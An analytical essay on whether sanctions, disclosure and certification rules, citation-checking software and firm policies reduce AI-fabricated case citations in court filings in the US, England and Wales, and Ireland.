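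Lawyers who file false citations risk their reputations as well as a fine, so the size of the fine matters less and unchecked briefs are harder to explain as a rational gamble. Many of the lawyers in these cases probably underestimated the risk or never thought about it. A larger fine would affect them only if it made them think about the risk before filing.

### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but people seem to respond differently. In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. A longer prison sentence does little to deter someone who expects to get away with the crime. This research is mostly about ordinary crime, so it applies to lawyers only by analogy. Lawyers have more to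 lose than most offenders and may weigh the risks more carefully, but a lawyer rushing to meet a deadline can ignore an unlikely penalty as easily as anyone else.

A lawyer is punished only if someone notices the false citation and the judge then decides to impose a penalty. Only 27% of the lawyer entries in Charlotin's database record a financial penalty. Suppose that the 50% in the worked example was only the chance that someone noticed, and that 27% of those lawyers then paid $3,000. The expected fine would fall to about $40, and checking would cost more than it saved until the fine reached about $44,000. This calculation understates the deterrent, because some judges had not yet ruled and others imposed non-monetary penalties.

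In this model, a $3,000 fine for every lawyer whose false citation is discovered would deter as much as a fine of about $11,000 for 27% of them. If Nagin's conclusion holds for lawyers, the smaller and more certain fine would deter more. But judges would have to punish lawyers they now excuse, such as the one in *Dec v. Mullin*, whose explanation the Seventh Circuit found plausible.

In principle, England and Wales rely more on the certainty of punishment, since the Ayinde judgment makes referral to a regulator the likely response to any false citation. But courts do not always follow that approach, and regulators can be slow. American penalties can be slow too. The Delaware judge who fined two lawyers but spared their local counsel was ruling on a brief from the previous year, Law360 reports. During such delays, lawyers can file many more unchecked briefs, and others have no penalty to learn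 from.

### Lawyers who do not weigh the risk

The model holds only if lawyers know the odds. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) describes a survey of 506 lawyers, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those at law firms, 34% had received no AI training, down from 45% a year earlier. Inaccurate output was among their greatest worries about AI, so most of them probably know that chatbots make mistakes. But knowing this does not help a lawyer who does not realise that a search summary, an editing program's suggestion or a colleague's draft came from AI.

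Self-represented litigants are likely to know even less. *The New Pro Se* (2026), from the University of Miami's Law & AI Lab, examined complaints, the documents that begin lawsuits, in federal civil rights and other statutory cases. The self-represented complaints that showed signs of AI drafting cited more authorities than other complaints and came disproportionately from first-time filers. These filers have had no earlier warning from a judge, and few are likely to follow news about sanctions against lawyers.

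Even lawyers who know the risk can trust a tool too much. At the 1% error rate in the table, a lawyer would spend $60,000 on checks for each brief found to contain a false citation. After dozens of checks that find nothing, a lawyer may naturally stop checking, especially if the tool comes from a respected supplier. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case in October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

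Suppliers' warnings may encourage lawyers to leave some citations unchecked. In *Flowz Digital*, which involved Lexis+ AI, the judge noted LexisNexis's advice that users should always review any citation that has no link. A busy lawyer could easily conclude that citations with links were safe. The judge held that good-faith use of a reputable AI tool "is no excuse".

It is less clear that lawyers' trust in AI is growing overall. In the Law360 survey, the share of law firm lawyers using AI at least three times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year, but the share of these frequent users who felt positive about it fell from 73% to 51%. This may be because the newer users are less enthusiastic than the early ones. A lawyer who dislikes AI can also fail to check its output.

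The model also assumes that the same person saves the time and bears the risk. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, one lawyer uploaded a draft to his firm's own AI platform and asked it to add case law. According to Vaquill AI, the two other lawyers the judge fined had signed the motions but apparently never received them for review. In the Delaware case, the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The threat of a fine cannot make lawyers review a document they never see, although it does give them a reason to refuse to sign it.

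Garner points out that law firms have long left citation checking to junior lawyers and staff. This system depends on trust at every stage, and any of these people may now have used a chatbot. He recommends that senior lawyers do some of the checking themselves, and thinks adding more layers of staff would not help. Fines on the lawyers who sign filings encourage firms to involve senior lawyers in checking.

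### Lawyers who do it again

The most obvious reason to doubt that fines work is that some lawyers reoffend. In February 2025, a federal court in Pennsylvania sanctioned Raja Rajan, a New Jersey lawyer, for citing nonexistent, overruled and irrelevant cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and take training on AI and legal ethics. After the case ended, his opponent asked for travel costs for a cancelled deposition. Rajan objected in a filing that again contained citations invented by AI.

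In April 2026, Judge Kai Scott fined Rajan $5,000 and ordered more training, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026). Rajan had proposed a "modest deterrent penalty" of $950 because he had already paid more than $73,500 in sanctions. Scott was not convinced that a much smaller penalty would address repeated misconduct, and said she would refer him for discipline if he did it again. The $73,500 is far more than his first fine for false citations, so it presumably includes sanctions for other conduct. It is also six times the break-even figure in the worked example, so he had a strong financial reason to check a short filing about travel costs.

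Christopher Kachouroff, the MyPillow lawyer, also received a second fine for a false citation less than a year after the first. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York case that ended because of a lawyer's false citations, Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that the lawyer had failed to "learn from his mistakes" (National Law Review, *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation*, 2026). Law360 reports that he still gave the lawyers who had uncovered the problem the "runaround" when they tried to collect their money. An Ohio judge who punished two lawyers for repeated false citations in February 2026 called it the worst breach of Rule 11 in his 46 years on the federal bench (Perez, *'Almost At A Loss For Words'*, 2026).

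Some repeat offenders reveal little about deterrence, because they committed all their offences before any court had punished them. The Indiana lawyer filed all three of his faulty briefs before the judge sanctioned him, and William Panichi's four cases fell within 30 days. Rajan and Kachouroff are better evidence, because courts had fined both of them before they reoffended.

Repeat offenders seem to be rare. Only five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's study of 114 cases. Perhaps one public embarrassment is enough to deter most people. But her data end in October 2025, which left many of these lawyers little time to offend again, and courts may have missed some later false citations. For the few who continue after a fine, removal from the case or suspension is more promising than a slightly larger fine, because it protects the court even if the lawyer doesn't learn from it.

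### The missing denominator

Better detection could raise the number of known incidents even if lawyers become more careful. Opponents and judges now look for fabricated cases, and courts have criticised lawyers who miss them. This vigilance raises the count at first, although it should also deter people by making punishment more certain. Some filings would have attracted attention at any time. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes a Texas brief whose only real case was one the opposing lawyers had supplied.

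The count also depends on what judges write. Garner searched Westlaw in late July 2026 for rulings that used "artificial" and a form of "hallucinate" in the same paragraph, and found 475. Yet Westlaw had already put hallucination warnings on 797 decisions by early June. Many of those decisions probably use different words. In its *Whiting* opinion, the Sixth Circuit never expressly attributes the false citations to AI, as ComplexDiscovery notes. Judges may also have become more willing to discuss errors they would once have left unmentioned.

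The largest gap in the evidence is the number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI. The 361 lawyer cases in the first 283 days of 2026 put the full year on pace for about 466, or 2.25 times the 2025 total. If AI-assisted filings also grew 2.25 times, the rate of known cases per AI-assisted filing would be unchanged, but if they grew faster, the rate would have fallen, as it would if sanctions were deterring lawyers.

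Nobody counts AI-assisted filings, but Shah and Levy (2026) give the closest estimate in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. They drew a random sample of 200 federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and tested them with Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms seem rare. The share it flagged rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026.

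In a survey, the legal technology company 8am found that the share of legal professionals using general-purpose AI tools for work rose from 31% to nearly 70% in a year, ABA Journal reports. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that the survey covered more than 1,300 people in September and October 2025, and that most firms still had no formal AI policy or training.

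| Measure of AI use | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal complaints flagged as containing AI text (Shah and Levy) | 10.5% | 18.0% | 1.7 times |
| Law firm lawyers using AI at least three times a week (Law360) | 27% | 47% | 1.7 times |
| Legal professionals using general-purpose AI (8am) | 31% | nearly 70% | about 2.2 times |

By these figures, known lawyer cases grew either about as fast as AI use or roughly 30% faster. Neither result suggests that sanctions had a large effect in 2026, but the estimates are too rough to rule one out. Shah and Levy's last two percentages represent only 21 and 36 flagged complaints, so the true growth in AI use could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly threefold. The rate of known false citations per AI-assisted complaint could therefore have doubled or fallen by a fifth.

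None of the three measures counts briefs, which matter most. Complaints mainly set out facts and usually cite fewer cases than briefs do. Shah and Levy's sample also mixes complaints by lawyers and self-represented litigants, and it leans towards lawyers because of how the public archive they used collects documents. The surveys include lawyers who use AI only for emails or summaries, although Law360 found double-digit growth in the use of AI to prepare court filings. Most of the increase 8am found came before 2026.

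Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls AI-detection software "a suspect research method." Shah and Levy's detector raised only one false alarm among 800 older complaints, which is reassuring but doesn't show how much AI text it misses. *The New Pro Se* used its own method and reached a broadly similar figure, flagging a net 13.9% of self-represented complaints written since generative AI became widespread, excluding those on standard forms. The Georgetown response also objects that Shah and Levy neglect other causes of self-representation, such as the economy. This matters for their argument that AI has brought more people to court without lawyers, but less for measuring AI use. The response also wrongly says that all 1,600 complaints came from self-represented litigants.

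Earlier growth is even harder to attribute to AI use alone. Between 2024 and 2025, known cases involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold, while the share of complaints with AI-generated text only tripled. Much of the jump in cases probably came from better detection and recording, because Charlotin started his database in April 2025 and courts were paying more attention. The two growth rates were much closer in 2026. Deterrence could have helped narrow the gap, but so could the end of a one-time improvement in detection.

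Lawyers who already use AI can use it more often and file more, even though the share of lawyers using it cannot keep doubling. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (June 2026) reported that 83% of more than 700 lawyers surveyed used AI at work. Shah and Levy found that cases in which the parties had lawyers produced 22.5 docket entries in their first 180 days in mid-2025, compared with 18.2 before AI. Liu and colleagues expect cheaper drafting to increase filings further. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so false citations could multiply even if the error rate per citation stayed the same.

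Garner is confident that lawyers' incentives have changed, but he doubts that anyone can yet say whether their habits have. No bar association surveys how carefully lawyers check citations, and firms have little reason to publicise improvements they made after an embarrassing mistake.

He compares sanctions to speed cameras, which make drivers more careful but not more principled, and only while the cameras keep catching people. Discipline that comes from fear, he writes, is "only as durable as the odds of getting caught". Fabricated cases are easy to catch. As tools improve, he expects the remaining errors to be older, subtler kinds, such as a real case stretched beyond what it decided or a quotation trimmed until its meaning changes. A fall in fabricated cases would therefore not prove that lawyers had started reading the cases they cite.

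A more direct test would be to check every citation in a random sample of briefs from each year and compare the error rates. This would count false citations even if no judge had noticed them or discussed them in a ruling. Shah and Levy plan to look for hallucinated citations in the text of federal complaints, which would be a start.

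## Rules and checks beyond sanctions

Sanctions come after a false citation has reached a judge. Courts, regulators and law firms have also tried to stop false citations earlier, by requiring people to disclose AI use, certify their authorities or check them with software. Each measure addresses only some of the ways that errors get past lawyers, and there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

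### Disclosing AI use

Individual American judges made the first rules. In May 2023, days after the fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca* became news, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against a traditional source. Other federal and state judges followed with standing orders, which apply to every case before the judge who issues them.

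The requirements vary. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from an official advisory body in England and Wales, quotes two American examples. A September 2024 local rule of the Northern District of Texas requires anyone filing a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page, and the judge can then ask which parts were prepared with it. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania requires lawyers and self-represented litigants in his cases to identify the AI-generated passages, name the tool, explain how they used it, and certify that they have verified every citation.

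Disclosure helps judges and opponents see which filings deserve a closer look, but it works only if the filer knows that AI was involved. The Washington lawyer whose editing programs may have added quotations to his brief would not have known he had anything to disclose. Disclosure also depends on honesty. The lawyer in *Flowz Digital* did not comply with a disclosure order, but when the judge noticed the errors, the order still gave him a clear reason to ask about AI.

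Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads, because a notice that appears on most briefs doesn't help a judge decide which ones to check. A disclosure rule has to define which uses count, a further difficulty identified by the Civil Justice Council's working group on AI. Few people would want a notice about spelling correction, but the group could not agree on whether to worry about legal research software, which can supply false citations.

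### Certifying the authorities

A certificate about the citations themselves avoids much of this difficulty, because the person signing need not know where an error came from. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". Unlike a standing order, which covers only one judge's cases, the amendment covers the state's courts. UNC Law Library sees the amendment as a sign of how much work hallucinations create for court staff.

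The Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber now requires more detail on its claim form for judicial review. The old form asked the lawyer to confirm only the facts and matters stated in it. On the new form, the lawyer signs a statement of truth that every cited authority exists, that a reader can find it using the citation given, and that it supports the point it is cited for. The tribunal plans similar changes to its other forms. It warned that lawyers who sign the statement and cite false authorities should ordinarily expect a referral to their regulator.

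The last part of the statement matters most, because a lawyer cannot honestly sign it without reading each case. The form also makes one person responsible for everyone's work. Zubair Rasheed signed the old form without checking the grounds his brother had drafted. The new form would have required him to address each authority directly.

He might have signed anyway, as many American lawyers have signed briefs they hadn't read despite the certification in Rule 11. Signing a new statement can become just as routine. The tribunal described the form in a ruling dated November 2025, which was too early to report any effect. The statement also binds only legal representatives, while litigants in person account for most of the British incidents in Lee's collection.

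### Whether existing duties are enough

The usual objection to such rules is that they repeat duties people already owe. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants in all appeals before it to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had reviewed its output for accuracy. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024 after public comment. Elrod's later remark in *Fletcher* that the existing rules are "well equipped" for AI cases fits that decision. A lawyer in Dallas must disclose AI use in a brief to the federal trial court, but the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, has no such rule.

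Citing a fabricated case was already misconduct, so the objection is right about the content of the duties. But few of the lawyers who did so thought it was allowed. They failed to check their citations, and a question on a form might prompt them to check before filing. Raymond Brescia, a law professor whose work Rodriguez discusses, expects sanctions to deter some misuse but argues that rules applying before filing should complement them. The Upper Tribunal changed its form because fictitious citations had kept increasing after the widely reported Ayinde judgment and new guidance from the Law Society.

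The objection is more convincing against disclosure than against certification. A careful lawyer gains nothing by naming a chatbot and may attract needless suspicion, but signing a statement about the citations takes almost no extra work. The objection is weakest for self-represented litigants, who owe no professional duties and may never have heard of Rule 11.

### Rodriguez's amendments to Rule 11

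Rodriguez would make false citations easier to punish and more expensive for those who file them. He first wants the committee that drafts the federal civil rules to explain what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves. At a minimum, lawyers would have to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and review AI-generated arguments for logic, clarity and merit. They could not delegate these duties to a colleague, a paralegal or a program. His draft leaves the wording of the certification unchanged, so this standard would appear only in the committee's guidance. The ban on delegation would need careful wording, because large firms could hardly function if a senior lawyer had to repeat every check a junior had made.

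His second proposal would end the dispute over bad faith by adding an objective standard to the rule for sanctions proceedings that a judge starts. Under that standard, a New York judge could have sanctioned Michael Cohen's lawyer for carelessness alone.

The third proposal would remove the 21-day safe harbour for fake authorities. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer called Hal who cites nonexistent cases and withdraws them within the 21 days after his opponent, Hillary, alerts him. Hillary cannot recover the cost of discovering the fakes, and Hal, who has suffered no penalty, does it again in his next brief. Under the draft, Hillary could file her motion immediately, with a sworn statement describing her search for the cases. Withdrawing the brief would no longer protect Hal, though the judge could take it into account.

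The draft seems narrower than Rodriguez intends. He says in his explanatory note that it covers fictitious quotations and other false representations of law, but the proposed text mentions only "non-existent legal authorities". A lawyer who attributed invented quotations to real cases could argue that the safe harbour still applied.

Rodriguez expects critics to say that this would discourage lawyers from arguing forcefully for their clients. He answers that forceful advocacy does not require fake law. His answer is persuasive for nonexistent cases, but less so for "other false representations of law", because lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a decision means. The narrower text may therefore be the better rule.

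Finally, he would let judges award legal fees when they raise the matter themselves. In a 2005 survey, 55% of federal trial judges thought Rule 11 should compensate people as well as deter misconduct. Some judges already stretch the rule this way. In *Seither & Cherry*, a 2025 case in Michigan, the judge acknowledged that penalties ordinarily go to the court but preferred to give the money to the party harmed by the false citations.

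These changes would mainly affect lawyers who weigh the risk of punishment. The draft also keeps Rule 11's exclusion of discovery motions, a gap that mattered in *Johnson v. Dunn*.

The proposals have no official status. Amending a federal civil rule normally takes about three years, because an advisory committee must publish a draft for comment before the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress consider it. Rule 11 has not changed in substance since 1993. A separate federal committee published a draft rule on machine-generated evidence in August 2025, but it covers what a court may accept as proof and would not affect fake cases cited in briefs.

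### The Civil Justice Council's review

In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council asked a working group under Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge, whether lawyers need new rules on preparing court documents with AI. In its interim report of February 2026, the group proposed none for skeleton arguments or for the documents in which each side states its case, provided that a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. It reasoned that citing fictitious material already breaches lawyers' duties. It also thought that AI use would soon be hard to distinguish from ordinary legal software use, and that declarations of AI use would raise more questions for the court and cause delay. Naming the tool could also suggest that responsibility had passed from the lawyer to the software.

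In its April response to the consultation, the Bar Council (2026) said barristers' existing standards were robust enough. Most other respondents took a similar view of legal drafting, according to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026). Weightmans, a law firm, had also responded to the consultation and welcomed the result on behalf of insurers who use AI. The consensus reflects what the profession prefers, and lawyers have an obvious interest in avoiding new obligations.

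The final report followed in late October. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, it makes 15 recommendations and would still not require lawyers to declare AI use in their arguments. The working group instead wants a practice direction, an official supplement to the court rules, that sets out lawyers' responsibility for checking AI output and the existing sanctions for misuse. A separate committee would have to write the practice direction. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the group also wants regulators to consider joint guidance and to include responsible AI use in professional training. Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026) adds that the group rejected a requirement to ask the court's permission before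 using AI.

The group did recommend new declarations for evidence. Witnesses of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers are unsure what "influenced" means, and that even routine preparation and research might count. Expert witnesses would have to disclose AI-generated content in enough detail for opponents to test it. The Civil Justice Council cites a 2025 survey of 525 experts, 20% of whom had used AI in their work as expert witnesses. Such a disclosure might have exposed the fake citations in the Stanford professor's evidence earlier, but it would not cover a fabricated case in a skeleton argument.

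Litigants in person were outside the group's remit. The group suggested in its interim report that a declaration on their documents might alert judges to possible errors, though some people would ignore the requirement. It did not want to discourage them from using AI, which can help people without a lawyer. In its final report, it asked the Council to urgently consider guidance for litigants in person.

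*UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports that Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, wants courts to tell litigants at the start of a case that they must check their authorities, and that unreasonable expense caused by AI may count against them when the court decides costs. He thinks existing costs powers are sufficient. He would treat a person who honestly believes a chatbot differently from one who keeps relying on a case after learning that it is fake. An early warning would reach people before their first mistake, which a sanction cannot do. Birss has suggested page limits for litigants in person, according to Legal Futures, which would give judges less to read but would not make the remaining citations more accurate.

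### Ireland's practice directions

Ireland already has the kind of practice direction that the English working group recommends. The High Court in Dublin issued HC142 on 29 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. McCann FitzGerald's *Practice Direction HC142* (2026) explains that the direction applies to every court document prepared after that date, even in older cases. The Court of Appeal's direction took effect on the same day, according to the Courts Service of Ireland's *New Practice Directions on the responsible use of Gen AI* (2026).

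HC142 requires people to verify any AI-generated material they put before the court. It applies to lawyers, witnesses, experts and the parties themselves, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court practice direction imposes verification requirement on use of generative AI* (2026). It therefore covers the self-represented litigants whom the Upper Tribunal's new statement misses. The Journal's *Using AI in court?* reports that lawyers who submit inaccurate material may have to pay costs personally or be referred to their regulator. The Courts Service of Ireland's *Guidance on using AI in court proceedings* warns the public that a judge may strike out a claim or defence over inappropriate AI use. It also gives the wording of the declaration witnesses must include in sworn statements to confirm that AI did not generate the substance.

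Like the English working group, the Irish judges left existing duties in place. Law Society of Ireland's *High Court expects 'human supervision' of GenAI* (2026) stresses that using AI does not change anyone's obligations to the court. Whether litigants must disclose AI use is less settled. Mondaq's *Apparent obligation on litigation parties to disclose use of AI* reads an earlier Court of Appeal decision as requiring both lawyers and lay litigants to tell the court and the other side about AI research. It sees "a certain logic" in the approach taken in Victoria, Australia, because lawyers there already have a duty not to mislead the court and lay litigants do not. By early December, the Irish directions had been in force for only three months, too short a time to judge their effect.

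### Checking by machine

Software can do some of the checking more cheaply than a lawyer can. A citation checker picks out text that looks like a citation, such as "925 F.3d 1339", and searches for it in a database of decisions. If it finds an entry, it compares the case name, court and year with those in the filing. In *Mata*, this check would have found *J.D. v. Azar* at the citation given for *Varghese*. A plain lookup generates no text, so it cannot invent a match as a chatbot can. It can still accept a fake case if it compares only the numbers, or reject a real one that is missing from the database.

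Other errors need different checks:

| Error | What the software compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | The citation and a database | Missing decisions look fake |
| Wrong name, court or year | The citation and the database entry | Abbreviations and typing errors cause false alarms |
| Invented quotation | The quoted words and the full decision | Legitimate edits to a quotation may not match |
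| Real case that does not support the point | The lawyer's claim and the full decision | The software has to interpret both |

The last check is much harder because it requires legal interpretation. The software has to identify exactly what the lawyer is claiming, find the relevant passage, and distinguish the court's ruling from an argument that the court merely describes. It also has to determine whether later courts have overruled the decision. For the second brief that got the MyPillow lawyers into trouble, a lookup would have found *Capital Solutions*, and a comparison of courts would have shown that the Tenth Circuit did not decide it. But detecting that the judge had not relied on the constitutional clause in question would have required interpreting the ruling.

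Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of their test excerpts, yet most of the passages that GPT-5 flagged were not among the known errors. False citations are probably much rarer in ordinary filings, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose that a checker catches 84% of false citations, about GPT-5's rate in that test, and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The second figure is an assumption for illustration. For every 1,000 citations, the results would be:

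| False citations | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 (the GPT-5.1 rate) | 55 | 47 | 54% |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

These flags would help a lawyer check a chatbot's draft, but a court that used them on every filing could spend nearly all its time reviewing sound citations. Simply looking up whether each case exists should raise fewer false alarms, so courts could screen for nonexistent cases more easily than for real cases that do not support the argument.

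It is unclear whether any court routinely screens filings on arrival. In *Mata*, *Ayinde*, *Payne* and the MyPillow case, people found the false citations after the court had accepted the documents. Judges can use checking products such as Thomson Reuters' Quick Check Judicial, which analyses both sides' briefs. A lookup built into the filing system could help more if it showed the results to the person filing. A self-represented litigant would then learn that a case could not be found, before a judge or opponent wasted time on it. Rejecting the document automatically would be riskier, because a gap in the database could keep a valid claim out of court.

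Many of the people who promote these tools also profit from them. Charlotin sells a checker, and his database is the main source of figures on fabricated citations. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis sell both AI research tools and citation checkers. Their checkers may be good, but a claim of high accuracy means little unless the seller gives both the share of errors missed and the share of false alarms. Someone also has to act on the results. Jennifer DeMaster's Westlaw citation report did not keep the nonexistent cases out of the first MyPillow brief.

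### Checking by firms

Firms can make sure that someone reads the cited authorities before a lawyer signs a filing, but many policies focus on whether staff may use AI. Tahir Mohammed told the Upper Tribunal that his firm used AI only for administrative tasks such as summarising decisions, not for grounds of appeal or skeleton arguments. A fake case still got into grounds he wrote himself, probably through a Google search. The firm then banned AI tools entirely and promised to check citations against BAILII, a free database of British and Irish judgments. The checks are more useful than the ban because they would catch a fake case even if nobody realised AI had produced it.

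A policy that requires checking can also fail, as it did at Pinsent Masons, where one senior solicitor relied partly on another's review. A firm could reduce this risk by having one named person, other than the drafter, open every cited authority and log each check. This would be more of a burden than a written policy, especially for a lawyer who works alone.

Regulators can attach conditions before a firm starts work. The Civil Justice Council describes Garfield Law, an English firm that uses AI to produce simple court documents. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) required the firm to designate solicitors who remain accountable for meeting professional standards. When the SRA announced the firm's approval in 2025, it said that the system would not be able to propose case law. That restriction removes an obvious source of fabricated cases and may suit simple debt claims, but lawyers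 need case law to prepare an appeal.

The best figures on a firm's overall record come from *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which the law firm's review of 2,400 other citations found no additional fabricated cases. If those citations were a random sample of the firm's work, its fabrication rate would probably be below about one in 800, far lower than GPT-5.1's rate of about one in 15. But lawyers may have written most of those filings without AI, so the result does not show that the firm's AI policy prevented errors.

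Training has a poor record among lawyers whom courts have already sanctioned. Raja Rajan filed more false citations after a court-ordered course, and Heather Hersh filed the *Fletcher* brief soon after assuring a court that her firm had taken steps to improve. These two cases are weak evidence about training in general, because lawyers it helped would not have come back before a judge. The Upper Tribunal noted that some advisers may not have had specific guidance on AI. Mohammed said that the Immigration Advice Authority had issued none, and the judges suggested that it consider doing so.

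Court records mostly show the policies that failed, so outsiders cannot compare firms that check every authority with firms that only circulate a policy. Firms could make that comparison possible by recording how many false citations their reviewers find before filing, and by sharing the totals with a regulator without naming clients or lawyers.
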